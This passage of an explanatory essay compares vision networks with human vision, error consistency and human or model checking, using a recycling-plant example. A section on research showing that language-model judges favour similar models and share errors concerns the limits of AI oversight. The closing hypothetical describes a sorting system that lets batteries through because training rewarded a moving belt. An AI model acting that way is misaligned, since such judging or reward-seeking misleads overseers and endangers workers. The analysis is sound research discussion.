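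In simulations that Bowers and colleagues describe, researchers added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, in a position that depended on the category. If a monkey's IT neurons responded similarly to cars and planes but differently to fruit, for example, the researchers could put the patches for cars and planes close together and the patch for fruit far away. A network trained on these pictures learned to classify them by the patches. Its similarity matrix matched the monkey's about as well as that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. Other patch positions lowered the match.

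The researchers chose the positions to produce this result, so it shows that a high score can come from an irrelevant feature, but not how often this happens. Ordinary photographs contain a weaker form of this problem. Shape and texture usually occur together, so a network that represents texture may predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) notes more generally that comparing similarity matrices does not reveal which features a system uses for its task.

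One weakness of predicting neurons by fitting weights is that even untrained networks, which can't recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. Bowers and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Elmoznino and Bonner, in which networks predicted visual cortex better when their representations varied along more dimensions, whatever their design or training.

Newer methods are more demanding. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) first uses repeated brain scans to find the dimensions of a person's response that are reproducible. It then checks which of them can be recovered from a model and which from another person's brain. This comparison reveals mismatches that prediction accuracy alone can hide.

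Very different models have looked equally brain-aligned on conventional measures. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that each brain region has its own pattern of relationships with all the other regions, so a model that matches one region should reproduce that region's pattern. The paper concludes that conventional measures may be good enough for finding models that predict neural responses, but that claims that models and brains compute in similar ways may need stronger evidence.

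### From tested images to untested ones

A random sample can justify some extrapolation. If the model agreed with the workers on all of 1,000 photographs drawn at random from the plant's archive, the manager could be 95% confident that it would disagree with them on less than about 0.3% of the archive. But this estimate would not apply to photographs taken after the plant changes its lamps or starts accepting a new kind of waste.

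Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, review several failures of this kind. Networks trained on one image distortion became better than people at it but hardly improved on others. Even training on six types of altered image, including salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots), did not help them with uniform noise, which people would consider similar. In another study, networks with 70–80% accuracy on standard photographs mostly fell below 20% when the same kinds of object appeared from slightly unusual viewpoints. The researchers had searched for difficult viewpoints, but people recognised the published examples at once.

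Matches with the brain can be equally narrow. In a reply to Bowers and colleagues, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam describe their own comparisons of networks with human brain scans. The networks fully captured how lower visual areas represent photographs of real objects, but failed to capture how higher areas represent those photographs or how either level represents artificial images.

Wichmann and Geirhos propose a thought experiment with two sets of images. One contains adversarial images and unusual viewpoints that reduce a network's accuracy to zero but barely affect people. The other contains distorted images that people consistently get wrong and the network gets right. They argue that no one could assemble both sets if people and networks recognised images in similar ways. The errors need to be consistent because one could also build two such sets for a pair of people, using images that one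 of them got wrong through a momentary lapse.

Some researchers expect a match to carry over because people and machines face the same problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that both must extract the structure of the same world, and that evolution shaped human vision for tasks we also train networks to do, such as classifying images and separating objects from their background. Bowers and colleagues doubt that human vision evolved to classify objects. They favour the view that it builds a description of objects and their arrangement in space, which also serves reaching and navigation, and that classification is a by-product. If they are right, there is less reason to expect a network trained only to classify to converge on human representations.

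*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) provides the most direct support for carry-over. Among 491 vision models, those most aligned with people performed better when the kind of image changed and on "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that models often misclassify. The result therefore does not extend to real adversarial attacks.

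A comparison across existing models also can't show that alignment caused the robustness, because the aligned models may have had better training data. The AligNet experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the alignment of given models, and most of those models became better at unfamiliar tasks. Together, these studies make it reasonable to expect some carry-over from a well-aligned model, but the plant would still have to test the model on its own waste.

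### Whether such networks model human vision at all

Bowers and colleagues argue in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that researchers should judge models by controlled experiments, which change one property of an image and check whether people and the model respond the same way. Brain-Score instead averages over conditions. It includes the model-vs-human data, for example, but the average doesn't show how a model handled drawings compared with photographs.

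By their standard, networks explain almost no findings from the psychology of vision. They contrast the networks with JIM, a 1992 model that recognises simple line drawings from parts and the relations between them. JIM can't process a photograph, but it explains why people are so sensitive to how an object's parts fit together.

Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) reply in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses. Because networks can in principle implement any computation, the failure of some of them can't refute the whole class. Failures also lead to progress, as when the discovery of texture bias prompted new training methods. They think a good model should explain both controlled experiments and large collections of natural images. They also value models that accept any image as input, because researchers can then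 search for images that make the models fail.

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, defend the field using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science. In this account, members of a research programme hold a core of assumptions fixed while they test and revise a belt of hypotheses around it. For example, when planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet. Doerig and colleagues argue that we should judge network models by whether they keep producing new insights and testable predictions, and that the models meet this standard.

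Other replies are closer to the view of Bowers and colleagues. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argue that the mismatch between human and network strategies is growing as networks become larger and more accurate. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos see improvement, because newer networks make somewhat more humanlike errors and some have a humanlike shape bias. These positions may conflict less than they seem to, since a network can become more humanlike on one measure and less humanlike on another.

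Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam ask how replacing one black box, the brain, with another could count as understanding. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) welcome networks as a general framework that could cover many psychological phenomena. Schrimpf and several co-authors complain that the critics offer no alternative models and avoid public benchmarks. Bowers and colleagues respond that they do not want to abandon networks, and they include continued work on them among the approaches they recommend.

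Most participants in the dispute agree that the networks of 2023 failed to explain many facts about human vision and that psychology should help improve the networks, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. They disagree about whether predicting responses to many images is good evidence of a shared mechanism, and whether a model must be able to process photographs.

Wichmann and Geirhos call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance, and stress that this assessment reflects the state of the field in 2023. They also distinguish a *tool*, which is a means to an end, from a *model*, which expresses a theory of how something works. The philosopher Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026) that generic networks with few theoretical constraints do not meet the conditions for representing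 a system scientifically.

The recycling plant only needs a tool, so its model could be useful without explaining anything about human vision. But the supplier's claim is about one particular model. Golan and colleagues' defence is that networks in general can express any hypothesis about vision, which is not evidence that this model sees batteries as people do. The failures of older CNNs also do not prove that a new model has the same faults.

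### Whether superhuman accuracy requires nonhuman features

Wolff and colleagues hold that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not. A simple calculation shows that this is not always so. Suppose three workers each sort 90% of items correctly as "battery" or "not battery", and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

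0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The group scores 97.2%, better than any of its members, yet it uses only human features. A machine could gain the same advantage by having no lapses in concentration, storing more categories than a person can remember, or combining the same cues more accurately.

The claim would hold for a machine that was more accurate than the best possible use of the information people take in would allow. Nobody knows exactly where that limit lies, but the most common answer in a group is a useful reference. If a model is more accurate than individuals but no more accurate than the group's most common answer, it may just have fewer lapses. If it is also more accurate than the most common answer, it has some advantage that most of the group lacks, though this could still be better use of familiar cues.

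Athreya and Malladi report a suitable measure for silhouettes, which is the share of images on which a model gives the most common human answer. A model gets credit for repeating a mistake most people make, so the measure reflects similarity to people rather than skill, and scores on it did not track accuracy.

Superhuman accuracy does not prove that a model uses nonhuman features, although many models do. Experiments on nonrobust features showed that networks learn faint patterns that predict labels but hardly influence people.

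Features that people can't see can still be useful to a machine. An X-ray scanner that recognised batteries by their dense metals, for example, would be useful because it detected something workers can't see. Wichmann and Geirhos list scientific tools, such as programs that predict protein structures, that are valuable whether or not they work as a person would. They add that networks have revealed more information in ordinary images than some vision scientists had assumed.

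A network may use a feature that predicts the category only in the training images. Bowers and colleagues describe networks that learned to classify photographs by a single added pixel, even when people could barely see it. Wichmann and Geirhos give a more natural example. Photographers often set the lens to blur the background behind an animal, so a network could learn to detect animals from the blur.

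Whether a feature can be trusted depends mostly on why it predicts the category. The metal in a battery is part of what makes it a battery, so the X-ray feature should work in any plant. But if most of the training photographs of batteries came from a plant with yellow lamps, a model might learn to use yellow light as a cue and fail elsewhere. People can make the same kind of mistake, but a manager can more easily notice and question a cue that people also see.

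### When a person checks the model

Suppose a worker and the model both sort 1,000 photographs into "battery" and "not battery". The worker is wrong on 100 (10%) and the model on 50 (5%). If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the photographs, or five. If the worker is also wrong on every photograph the model gets wrong, both are wrong on 50, or 5%.

Suppose also that the plant checks again whenever the two disagree, and that the second check is right 80% of the time. The last column shows how many errors remain.

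| Relation between errors | Both wrong | Only the model wrong | Only the worker wrong | κ | Errors after the second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 5 | 45 | 95 | 0 | 33 |
| Half the model's errors shared | 25 | 25 | 75 | 0.29 | 45 |
| Nested | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.64 | 60 |

If the model's and the worker's errors are unrelated, checking reduces the model's 50 errors to 33. If the errors are nested, checking raises the total to 60, because the worker catches none of the model's errors and sometimes changes a correct answer to a wrong one. A more humanlike model, meaning one with a higher κ, therefore gains less from a human checker.

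If the errors are unrelated, there are 140 disagreements and the model is right in 95 of them, so a second look helps only if it is right more than about 68% of the time. This calculation assumes that the worker judges each photograph before seeing the model's answer. A worker who sees the answer first may simply accept it.

In the early ImageNet comparison, annotator A1 and GoogLeNet missed the same 30 of the 1,500 images. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only about five. A1 was still right on roughly 72 of the images that GoogLeNet missed, so a human check could have caught many of its errors, though fewer than if the errors had been unrelated.

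One advantage of nested errors is that people can foresee them. In the nested case, all 50 of the model's errors are among the 100 photographs that the worker gets wrong. If workers can tell which photographs they find difficult, the plant can send those items to a slower, better test. Unrelated errors are easier for a checker to catch, but a designer can't use human difficulty to anticipate them, because the model fails on 5% of the easy photographs and 5% of the hard ones.

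### When models check other models

If human checkers are too slow or expensive, the plant could use a second model. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of photographs would both be wrong on only 0.25% if their errors were unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models' errors are related, focusing on language models that grade or train other language models.

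They adapted κ in two ways. Their measure, CAPA, does not treat two different wrong answers as agreement, and it takes account of the probability that a model assigns to each answer. For multiple-choice questions with k options,

observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over options, of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

In these formulas, p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they assign to the correct option. CAPA combines observed and expected agreement as κ does. If both averages are 0.7 and there are four options, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

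In the first experiment, nine models judged answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects real ability, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a model from another company as 67% correct, but on the multiple-choice version of the test the first scored 41% and the second 51%.

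In the second experiment, small models labelled training data for larger ones. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, above the small models' own 79.2%, and the gains were larger on tasks where the two models had been less alike. The researchers also trained versions of the larger models on correct labels. On questions that these versions got wrong and the small model got right, the larger models trained on the small models' labels were right 42.2% of the time. They had apparently learned something from those labels that training on correct labels had not brought out.

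Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, a second model will be least useful for checking the first when both are very capable and people can no longer find the errors themselves.

Errors in the answer key could also explain the trend. Where the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong, as happens with ImageNet's faulty labels. Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of the trend, but this does not rule out errors in the key. Their models are now old and answered questions in text, so the figures may not apply to current vision models. The practical lesson still applies, so the plant should measure how often both of its models miss the same battery before relying on the second as a safeguard.

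### Shared representations and shared goals

In AI research, "alignment" can also mean that a system pursues goals its designers or users would accept. Representational alignment does not imply this. A burglar and a homeowner can recognise an open window equally well and agree about which other windows resemble it, but they want different things. Similarly, a sorting system could have exactly the workers' concept of a battery and still let batteries through, because its training rewarded it for keeping the conveyor belt moving.

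Sucholutsky and Griffiths ask whether we should care if AI systems represent the world as people do. They predicted from information theory, and then found in the 491 models, a U-shaped relationship between alignment with people and the ability to learn from a few examples. The most and least aligned models did better than those in the middle, so making a very unhumanlike model slightly more humanlike might not help it learn. They conclude that human alignment is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning from limited data, robustness and good generalisation, none of which measures a system's goals.

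Tests comparing robust models with one another showed that a model can be robust without sharing human categories. Likewise, the X-ray scanner could protect the plant without representing batteries as people do.

Shared concepts can still help a system pursue the right goal. An instruction to keep batteries out of the crusher works only if the system applies "battery" to everything the manager means by it, including a swollen phone battery or one sealed inside a toy. A system whose concept excludes these could follow the instruction and still cause a fire. The plant therefore needs to test separately whether the system recognises the batteries that matter and whether it removes them when doing so slows the belt.
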